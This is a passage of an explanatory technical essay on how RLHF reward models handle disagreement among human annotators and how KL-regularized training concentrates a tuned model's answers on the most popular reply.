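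The practical test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. For each one, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The distributional models did worse when the researchers compared replies by their average scores, at 30.5% for the mean-and-variance version and 32.1% for the version with a list of scores. Comparing replies by the first percentile of their distributions instead lowered these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. On ordinary requests, the distributional models matched annotators' judgements of helpfulness in roughly 66% of cases, against 68.2% for the ordinary reward model.

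The researchers created this disagreement by mixing data from two sets of instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about differences in taste. The first-percentile rule suits dangerous requests because it avoids replies that some people would strongly dislike. If a developer applied it to jokes or personal advice, it would mark down any answer that divided people and favour the safest one.

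The spread also can't show which opinions are held by the same people. The model draws the scores of two answers independently, so it can record that opinions differ about A and about B, but not that the people who love A are the ones who dislike B.

### Why comparisons cannot fix the spread

A more basic problem is that different spreads can explain the same comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every average and every spread by ten doesn't change the fraction inside Φ, so the predicted choices stay the same. Adding a constant to every average doesn't change them either. Since annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt could in principle have its own scale. A larger spread on one prompt than on another therefore doesn't prove that people disagree more about it.

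Their solution is to add two "anchor" labels for each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. In effect, they sort answers into bad, normal and good. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second. Its average and spread must then both be 1. If the chances are 84% and 16%, both must be 0.5. The two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, so only one average and spread fit.

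Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Two of their baselines were ordinary Bradley-Terry models, one trained on the share of annotators who chose each answer and the other only on the majority's choice. Training on shares gave smaller gaps between scores, just as a sixty-to-forty vote gives a gap of only 0.41. A small gap could mean that the two answers are equally good or that each has devoted supporters. A third baseline predicted an average and a spread without anchor labels.

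RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. Among models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, the ordinary model trained on shares reached 79.4% accuracy. The model with a spread but no anchors reached 78.7%, and models with anchors reached between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on where the labels came from. Adding the spread alone brought no gain, which supports the argument that comparisons don't determine the spread.

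Anchoring did not always improve accuracy. Among models trained on another dataset, MultiPref, one anchored version scored 58.2% on a second benchmark, while the ordinary model trained on shares scored 59.3%. Accuracy is also a limited test of this method, because a model can choose the better answer in a pair without correctly predicting how people's judgements split.

The thresholds come close to supplying a judgement that comparisons leave out, which is whether an answer is good enough. But in these experiments no person made that judgement. The labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, and the researchers placed the thresholds at fixed points in the range of those judges' scores. An answer above the upper threshold had scored well compared with the other answers in the training data. People who use the model might draw the line elsewhere, and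 they would probably disagree with each other about where.

### Training on how contested a choice is

Another approach keeps the single score but varies how far apart training pushes the scores of two answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Llama 3 70B, judge each pair of answers ten times to imitate ten annotators. They turned the votes into a margin, which is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for six to four and 1 for a unanimous vote. They subtracted this margin from the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the winner of a unanimous vote has to lead by more than the winner of a close one to reach the same loss.

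Training therefore pushes the two scores apart harder when the vote is unanimous. If the scores are equal, the push is 0.73 for a unanimous pair and 0.5 for an evenly split one, out of a maximum of 1. But an evenly split pair still has a recorded winner, and training pushes in its favour as hard as it would with the ordinary loss.

To test this, the researchers took 150 pairs of answers, 25 from each of six datasets. They asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and compared the averages with the reward model's predictions. For the 106 prompts with several correct answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626. For the 44 prompts with one correct answer, the correlation barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. It rose most, from 0.251 to 0.384, on prompts that had several correct answers and came from datasets the model had not trained on.

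Those are modest gains on a small test. Results were slightly worse on two of the six datasets, and with 25 pairs from each, differences of that size could be chance. The target was also three people's guesses about how ten people would vote, not real votes. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences. If ten samples from Llama agree more than ten people would, the margin will make a contested choice look settled.

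### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a set of them. For every pair of answers, the share of reward models that favour one answer should match the share of annotators who do. For the three jokes, 60% of the reward models would rank them A, B, C and 40% would rank them B, C, A. Each model represents a consistent point of view, which a spread around a single score cannot do. The method doesn't require data on which annotator made which choice.

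In this example the shares determine the rankings because no other mixture reproduces them, but in other cases several mixtures can fit the same shares. If annotators split evenly on every pair, half of them might rank the jokes A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both mixtures match the data, but joke A is everyone's second choice in the second mixture, while half the people rank it last in the first. Telling the mixtures apart requires several judgements from the same person about the same answers, and a record of who made them.

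## When annotators agree on one answer, and when they do not

A vote between two answers doesn't show why annotators chose one. They may choose an answer because it is correct, because it suits a taste they share, or because they had to pick something. The reason determines whether anything is lost when a model always gives the winning answer.

### Five kinds of vote

Some requests, such as one for the year of the first Moon landing, have one correct answer, and a model can give it every time without disadvantaging anyone. If annotators disagree about such a request, some of them are mistaken, and better-informed annotators should disagree less.

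Other requests could have many good answers, but one of the two that annotators compare is plainly better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example from the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. A Reddit user was dating a married man who had separated from his wife but still lived with her. One summary left out the separation, and all 22 annotators chose the other. Nothing is lost if a reward model learns to favour the chosen summary, though other summaries could be just as good.

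Annotators can also agree because they share a taste. Suppose 90 of 100 people prefer "Marmalade" to "Biscuit" as a name for a ginger cat, and nearly all of them would accept either. Their agreement does not make "Biscuit" a worse name. The preference might come from typicality bias, a tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. As with the coffee jokes, the loss from always suggesting "Marmalade" is small for each person but adds up over many requests.

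Gooding and Mansoor also show an even split. A Reddit user was planning a road trip across the United States, and 22 annotators divided 11 to 11 over two summaries of the post. One summary asked whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the other also asked for the best route. If the annotators were indifferent, always giving one of these summaries only reduces variety. If half of them cared about the route, the same half gets the worse summary every time.

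Favouring a single answer does the most harm when people disagree over values. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the pollster Merdeka Center, 49% wanted to keep the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% wanted equal treatment whatever a person's race or religion. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey and notes that 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A model that always argued for the more popular view would take one group's side on a question of justice because of a one-point lead.

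Even a question of fact can divide people in this way. Some Malaysians would say their country became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and others would say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. An annotator from Sabah who prefers 1963 is counting from a different event, not getting the date wrong.

### How often annotators divide, and over what

Studying why annotators disagree requires several judgements of the same pair, which the InstructGPT data mostly lacked. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets that have them. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They either chose the answer they preferred and marked the preference as slight or significant, or declared a tie. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair scored each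 answer separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

A pair counts as divided if annotators favoured different answers, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. Annotators divided over 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. The coffee jokes would probably not count as divided, because most readers would only slightly prefer one to the other. These figures therefore leave out many of the mild splits that this question is about.

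The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list in the same way. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | A request that divided annotators | Share in MultiPref | Share in HelpSteer2 |
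|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear what the user wants | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is a gold or a silver necklace a better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How do Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots differ? | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | What is Schrödinger's cat? | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
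| Refusal on grounds of ability | A sum written in garbled characters | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | Why are Latinos privileged? | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | How to find a generator of a group in number theory | 14% | 24% |

These causes call for different remedies. One reply to the PostgreSQL request described a robust and scalable database server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. The user presumably wanted one of these and could have said which. For the necklace question, one reply listed considerations in 356 words and the other said in 53 that it depends on the person. A clearer request would not settle this, because some readers want the list and others don't. The disputes about refusals are closer to the division over values,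 since they are about what an assistant ought to help with.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and points of view rather than annotators' errors. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of the divided pairs. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators, and the researchers' own labels matched only moderately, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study shows that most divided pairs give people a sensible reason to disagree, but it is weaker evidence that those reasons drove the choices.

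### How reward models score divided pairs

In theory, a reward model can record a close vote as a small gap between two scores. To test whether this happens with pairs the model has not seen, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and evaluated them on 500 other pairs. Some models learned from one combined label per pair, and others from every annotator's label, including dissenting votes.

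One model learned from the combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when no annotator opposed the majority's choice and 0.86 apart when most annotators saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 for divided pairs and 1.34 for pairs where each answer was significantly preferred by some annotators, which is 85% of the gap when no one opposed the majority. The model had learned something about when people find two answers equally good, but very little about when they prefer opposite answers.

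A likely reason is that answers people call equal are often alike, while answers that divide people often differ in length or format. A reward model that has learned that most people like longer answers will score the longer one higher, whether or not a particular reader agrees.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap could serve as a warning that a pair is contested. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen undivided one. Guessing gives 0.5. On unfamiliar pairs labelled by real annotators, the ordinary reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public models scored 0.40 and 0.49, so the size of the gap did not separate divided pairs from agreed ones. Training on every annotator's label did not help.

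Models that predict a spread as well as an average did better. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it picked the annotators' preferred answer much less often than an ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues changed the training so that the model also learned from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences. They also allowed one annotator's scores for two similar answers to rise and fall together. These changes raised the measure to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without reducing accuracy. A model that predicted the whole distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. At that level, a developer could use the warning to choose pairs to review, but would still miss many contested ones.

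Language models acting as judges, which now supply much preference data, have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge pairs from MultiPref. It named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%), and did so in 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Its preferences were also consistent across contested pairs. When one reply complied with a risky request and the other refused, it favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to replies that asked the user to clarify. Either approach is defensible, but preference data from this judge would train a model to avoid asking for clarification.

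### Removing the disagreements

Developers of many reward models remove the most contested pairs before training. *HelpSteer2* (2024) removed about 10% of its samples because annotators' helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points. It also discarded the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images and other media as well as text, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta filtered out pairs of similar responses before training its reward model, which removes many pairs in which an annotator would have seen little difference.

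For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators judge each pair of answers on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three judgements that were closest together, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three judgements were more than two points apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, which they took as a sign of low confidence and a source of noise in training. A weighted measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the earlier steps and to 0.878 after they dropped the pairs that rounded to zero.

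Much of that rise follows from the procedure, which measures agreement among judgements chosen because they agree. Suppose five annotators compare the coffee jokes, and three prefer joke A while two prefer joke B. The three closest judgements are the votes for A, so the dataset records a clear and unanimous preference for joke A. If four annotators had split two against two, with equally strong preferences on both sides, the procedure would have dropped the pair from the data.

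NVIDIA used the same procedure for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The paper explains that a large disagreement suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. Removing the pair protects the reward model from bad labels if annotators overlooked a factual error, but hides a real difference between people if the task was subjective. The reward model will still have to score answers to subjective tasks in training. The rule can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the ratings.

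Gooding and Mansoor tested how annotator agreement affects a reward model's quality. From Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the balanced set was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. They then used each reward model to train a summariser. Judged by overlap with reference summaries, the balanced set again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement set the worst.

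Their explanation is that annotators agree most when one summary is far better than the other, and a model trained only on such easy comparisons may learn superficial signs of quality. The choice of training data also affected which qualities the reward models judged well. The researchers compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation on which 1 is a perfect match. For factual consistency with the source, the high-agreement model reached 0.75 and the range model 0.35. For relevance, meaning how well a summary picks out the important content, the range model reached 0.74 and the high-agreement model 0.51. One would expect agreement to be a good guide to factual consistency, while deciding what matters in a story leaves more room for judgement.

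The evidence covers one task and small training sets. The random set also resembled the balanced one, because few comparisons had several annotators, so it is hard to tell how much the balancing contributed. The researchers measured accuracy in predicting people's choices, so the results don't show that a reward model trained this way would favour several acceptable answers instead of one.

### When people may accept several answers

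Chua and colleagues asked people whether each answer was acceptable, instead of having them compare or score answers. They generated prompts about language, religion, work and government from recurring topics in Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. Three language models answered each prompt. One was told to agree with the position in the prompt, one to disagree, and one to weigh both sides. Three randomly assigned participants marked each answer as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context and gave a short reason. The final data contained 963 judgements from 20 participants on 107 prompts.

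For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. For 21 prompts only one answer was, and for one prompt none was. Chua and colleagues call the additional answers "hidden consensus", because a procedure that keeps one winner per prompt would discard them. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted practical advice on how to respond to it, and two also accepted a reply that interpreted the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation rather than a personal insult.

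The figure of 79% sounds like evidence of several distinct and widely shared points of view, but it needs a comparison with chance. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 65%. Suppose that each of them accepted every answer with a probability of 0.65, regardless of what it said. The chance that at least two of three people accept a given answer is then

`3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72`

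Applying the same formula to three answers that each have a 0.72 chance of a majority gives a probability of about 0.80 that two or more of them get one. The whole pattern is close to what chance alone would produce:

| Answers accepted by a majority | Prompts observed | Prompts expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 85 | about 86 |
| One | 21 | about 18 |
| None | 1 | about 2 |

A stricter standard changes little. In 23 prompts, all three participants accepted two or more of the answers, and chance would give about 20.

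Chua and colleagues tested whether participants had accepted answers indiscriminately by checking how often each person's accepted answers also had majority support. The rates ranged from 71% to 100%, and people who accepted more answers did not appear to have lower rates. But someone who accepted answers at random would score about 88%, however many they accepted, because that is the chance that at least one of the two other participants accepts the same answer. The check therefore does not distinguish careful judgement from chance.

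Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner distorts which answers look popular. Answers in position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B received the most acceptances overall. But in 44 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, and the paper doesn't explain how the ties were broken. If ties went to the earliest letter, A, B and C would win about 56, 31 and 19 prompts by chance, even if people liked all three equally.

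None of this means that participants chose at random. They gave reasons for their choices, and they rejected all three answers only 6 times in 321, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The study shows that people often accept more than one answer when allowed to, as participants did in 70% of cases. It does not show that the additional answers represented structured alternatives, such as the views of different communities. With three randomly assigned participants per prompt, the study cannot show whether the same kinds of people accept the same kinds of answers.

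Two features of the design probably raised the acceptance rate. Participants were told that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept as many as they liked. The three models also did not always take their assigned positions, and their answers on sensitive topics sometimes converged on safe or hedged ones. A participant who accepted two such answers may have accepted the same point of view twice.

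### Does a forced choice manufacture agreement?

Chua and colleagues argue that forced-choice formats can "manufacture the convergence" that RLHF assumes, but they did not test this, since none of their participants made a forced choice. They also conflate choosing a winner with agreement between people. A forced choice always produces a winner, even when people disagree about which answer is better.

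Suppose 100 people compare two answers, 20 slightly prefer the first, and the other 80 have no preference. If everyone must choose and the 80 pick at random, the first answer wins by about 60 to 40. Two people chosen at random would then agree only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If people may declare a tie and the developers then drop the ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the first answer wins 20 to 0, but this unanimous result leaves out four fifths of the judgements.

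Ties are most common between closely matched models, where dropping them also changes the results most. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers and may call a tie. The median share of ties was 21.1% between nearly level models. Counting ties as half a vote for each side reduced the estimated lead of one model over another, especially where the lead was already small.

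A forced choice can produce real agreement if people with no preference do not choose at random, for example if most of them lean towards the longer answer or the one they read last. Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two good answers equal, because they wanted people to commit to a choice and look more closely at the differences. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and much of that gap came from slight preferences. The researchers suspect either that stronger models wrote more of the second answers or that people favour what they read last.

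Wang and colleagues also have evidence that a forced choice can uncover preferences that ratings miss. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score. But the filter, which keeps the three closest judgements, would produce some of this consistency by chance. If annotators had no preference and picked one answer at random as slightly better, the filter would still yield an overall preference in 25% of pairs with three annotators, 62.5% of pairs with four, and every pair with five. How far 45.5% exceeds chance therefore depends on how many pairs had more than three annotators.

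The vendor that supplies the annotators may also matter. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one vendor's judgements clustered around "better" for one answer or the other, while those of a second vendor, which handled the multilingual data, clustered around the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgements. The second vendor's prompts may also have been easier, which would have made the answers more alike.

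*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of annotation formats. In the study, 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and at another time they saw both answers and chose one or neither. Each pair was judged in both formats by two students.

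The format made little difference to how much the students agreed, which suggests that comparing answers side by side did not create the agreement. They made the same choice in 59% of pairs when they compared answers directly and in 54% when the researchers inferred their preferences from scores. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 and 0.38 respectively. If a student with no preference counts as agreeing with anyone, agreement was 81% for direct comparison and 86% for scoring.

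The question format made a large difference to which pairs the students disagreed about. The amount of disagreement over a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other, and only about a quarter of the most contested pairs in one format were also among the most contested in the other. Individual students gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time. Part of the apparent disagreement over a pair may therefore come from how the question was asked, and the same caution applies to the shares of divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues found.

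Dsouza and Kovatchev let students choose neither answer, and students did so in 20% of cases. Their result is evidence against the idea that comparison itself creates agreement, but it does not show what happens in a strict forced choice, where people must pick one answer.

People may also have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on research into opinion surveys, in which people often answer questions on which they have no view. They distinguish these non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot, faults in how a question measures preferences, and genuine preferences. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, they found that one person had scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the model asked how it could help.

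Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt twice, at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the constructed preferences involved a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on the reader's mood. These proportions apply only to cases selected for inconsistency. Across all the near-identical pairs that one person had rated twice, about 80% of the scores were within 15 points of each other.

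Both sets of ratings also differ somewhat from the usual RLHF task of comparing answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than judging an abstract quality, and that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences. They worry about requests that are contested or value-laden, and requests that give people little to have a preference about. If the person who scored "Hello" so erratically had to choose between two greetings, the data would include a choice that the person might reverse the next day.

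Repeated comparisons suggest this happens. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of personalised answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were the least stable, and the researchers left them out when they tested their models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and they did not notice 91% of the swaps. They may have forgotten choices they made carefully, but a strong preference should be harder to replace with its opposite.

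Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change the majority's verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The majority's verdict reversed on 18.6% of the prompts, because the less consistent annotators had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for people who rate most prompts as harmful. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

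They propose instead that developers repeat a small number of items in their data, which would help to distinguish stable preferences from indifference. Repeats would not show whether annotators interpret the criteria differently, however. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who always takes it to mean supportive would both choose consistently but still disagree about which response is better.

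## How training turns a small lead into a single answer

In the coffee example, the reward model scores joke A about 0.41 above joke B. The next stage uses these scores to train the language model. How often the tuned model still tells joke B depends largely on the objective, the quantity that training is designed to maximize.

### Training on the score alone

The simplest objective is the average score of the model's answers. If joke B scores 0 and joke A scores 0.41, a model that tells each joke half the time averages 0.20, one that tells A 60% of the time averages 0.24, and one that always tells A averages 0.41. Always telling A is therefore optimal, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives this as the reason pure reward maximisation can lead to mode collapse.

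A language model that maximises the average score always gives the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which annotators prefer one answer to another by 51% to 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first answer only slightly higher, but the language model gives that answer every time.

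If two answers tie for the top score, always giving one of them earns the same average score as any mixture of the two. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that putting all the probability on one tied answer is therefore optimal. An even split is also optimal, but the objective doesn't favour it.

### What the KL penalty changes

With the KL penalty, the objective becomes

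`J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β × E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]`

- π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to the prompt, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving it.
- r(y) is the reward model's score for the answer.
- E is the average over the tuned model's own answers.
- β is the strength of the penalty.

The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models match. Suppose the reference model tells jokes A and B equally often. A model that always tells A then has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 1, the penalty of 0.69 outweighs the score of 0.41, so leaving the model unchanged is better. At β = 0.02, the penalty is only 0.014, and always telling A is far better than an even split.

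The distribution that makes the objective as large as possible is

`π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z`

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

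`J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)`

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the tuned model matches π*, so the objective is highest when the two match.

Korbak interprets this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and human preferences as the evidence. On this view, the evidence counts 1/β times, so at β = 1 the sixty-to-forty vote counts once. At β = 0.1 it counts ten times, as if ten independent pieces of evidence all pointed the same way.

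Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z:

`π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)`

For the two jokes, the last factor is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the tuned model would tell joke A, first if the reference model told both jokes equally often, and then if it told B nine times as often as A.

| β | Factor in favour of A | Share of A, equal reference probabilities | Share of A, reference favours B nine to one |
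|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.02 | about 640 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The tuned model reproduces the annotators' split only in the top row with equal reference probabilities. In the last column, it mostly tells the less popular joke until β falls to about 0.18, and below that it mostly tells joke A.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this crossover and checks it in a small simulation. Two answers had scores of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model favoured the lower-scoring one. The formula put the crossover at β = 0.132, and the simulated model's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

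The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β from one project therefore means little in another whose scores have a different range.

### What the formula predicts for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. If the reference model gave both jokes equal probability, InstructGPT's optimum would be to tell joke B about once in 640 million requests. Even a 51-to-49 preference among annotators would become an 88-to-12 split in the tuned model's answers. For the tuned model to split its answers 60 to 40, the annotators would have had to split about 50.2 to 49.8.

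Such a low value is normal, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues compared several values and chose theirs because annotators rated the tuned models' answers best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and at 2. With β = 2 the formula gives joke A only 55%, so training would hardly have changed the model. Annotators rated the answers individually, so a model that gave the same good answer every time would not have been rated lower for it.

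OpenAI's training could not have reached the optimum, for several reasons:

- It used about 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt. Eight tries are too few to learn a ratio of 640 million to one, so most of what the model learned about a coffee joke must have come from other prompts.
- The answers came in 500 batches. The algorithm limited how far each update could usefully change the model's probabilities, and the learning rate was low.
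- The final version of InstructGPT also trained on ordinary internet text, which pulled the same parameters in another direction.
- The formula assumes that the model can produce any distribution of answers to any prompt, but the language model, like the reward model, uses the same parameters for every prompt.

The formula therefore gives the direction and end point of training, but not how far InstructGPT had moved when OpenAI stopped. Xiao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI limits the problem partly by stopping early. They add that stopping early cannot remove the bias, because the training target is biased.

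### What happens to minority preferences

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a tuned model practically ignores a minority's preferences. They assume that the reward model captures people's preferences exactly, that the language model can represent any distribution, and that training finds the optimum, so the collapse they describe can't come from faulty data or a weak reward model.

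The analysis mainly uses β = 1, where the scores alone would reproduce the annotators' split. The distortion then comes from the reference model. In the top row of the table, for example, a joke that 60% prefer gets 14% of the answers. If the reference model gives one of two answers almost all the probability, the tuned model does too, however the annotators voted. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance between distributions does not remove the effect.

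To measure how strongly real reference models favour one answer over another, the researchers used Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B to generate two answers to each of many prompts. The reference model very often made one answer overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that answer length causes the imbalance, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer.

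Small differences in token probability add up in the same way. If the tokens of one 100-token answer are on average 18% less probable than those of another, the whole answer is about 640 million times less probable, which is enough to cancel a sixty-to-forty preference even at InstructGPT's β. For longer replies such as personal advice, the reference model can therefore matter as much as the votes.

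But these are probabilities of exact texts. A model can phrase the same advice in thousands of ways, so the advice can remain common even when each wording of it is rare. The measurements therefore do not show that whole points of view disappear.

Slocum and colleagues look at the distortion that comes from a small β. They prove that if a share p of people prefer one of two answers, the optimum gives that answer a probability proportional to

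`π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)`

The same holds for the other answer, with its own share in place of p. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, β is 0.1, and the reference probabilities are equal, then the tuned model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

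One of their examples is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the scores reproduce these shares and the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the formula at β = 0.1 gives a higher minimum wage about 99.996% of the answers.

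The proof relies on the same idealised assumptions about fitting and optimisation as Xiao and colleagues' does. It also assumes that p reflects a real division of opinion. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that some amplification can help when annotators disagree because of random error, since it works like a majority vote. But a single β sharpens an 80-to-20 split over a date, where the 20% are wrong, exactly as much as one over a moral question.

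Both groups trace the problem to the KL penalty. The penalty carries over the reference model's bias, but the answers would be even less varied without it. The extreme concentration comes from making the penalty weak relative to the scores. A stronger penalty would preserve more variety. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, it kept more of the high-scoring answers but also left more probability on poor ones.

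### Collapse when the scores are equal

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue more broadly that this kind of training often has a collapsed optimum by construction, however well it runs, and that this can happen even when several good answers have the same score. The formula seems to contradict this. If r(A) equals r(B), the exponential factor is 1 for any β, so two jokes that the reference model produces equally often stay equally common.

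The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call an optimum diverse only if every high-scoring answer has a high probability. If two answers score equally, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. In one of their simulations, one of two equally good answers was 15 times as likely as the other both before and after training. Lowering β doesn't change this ratio.

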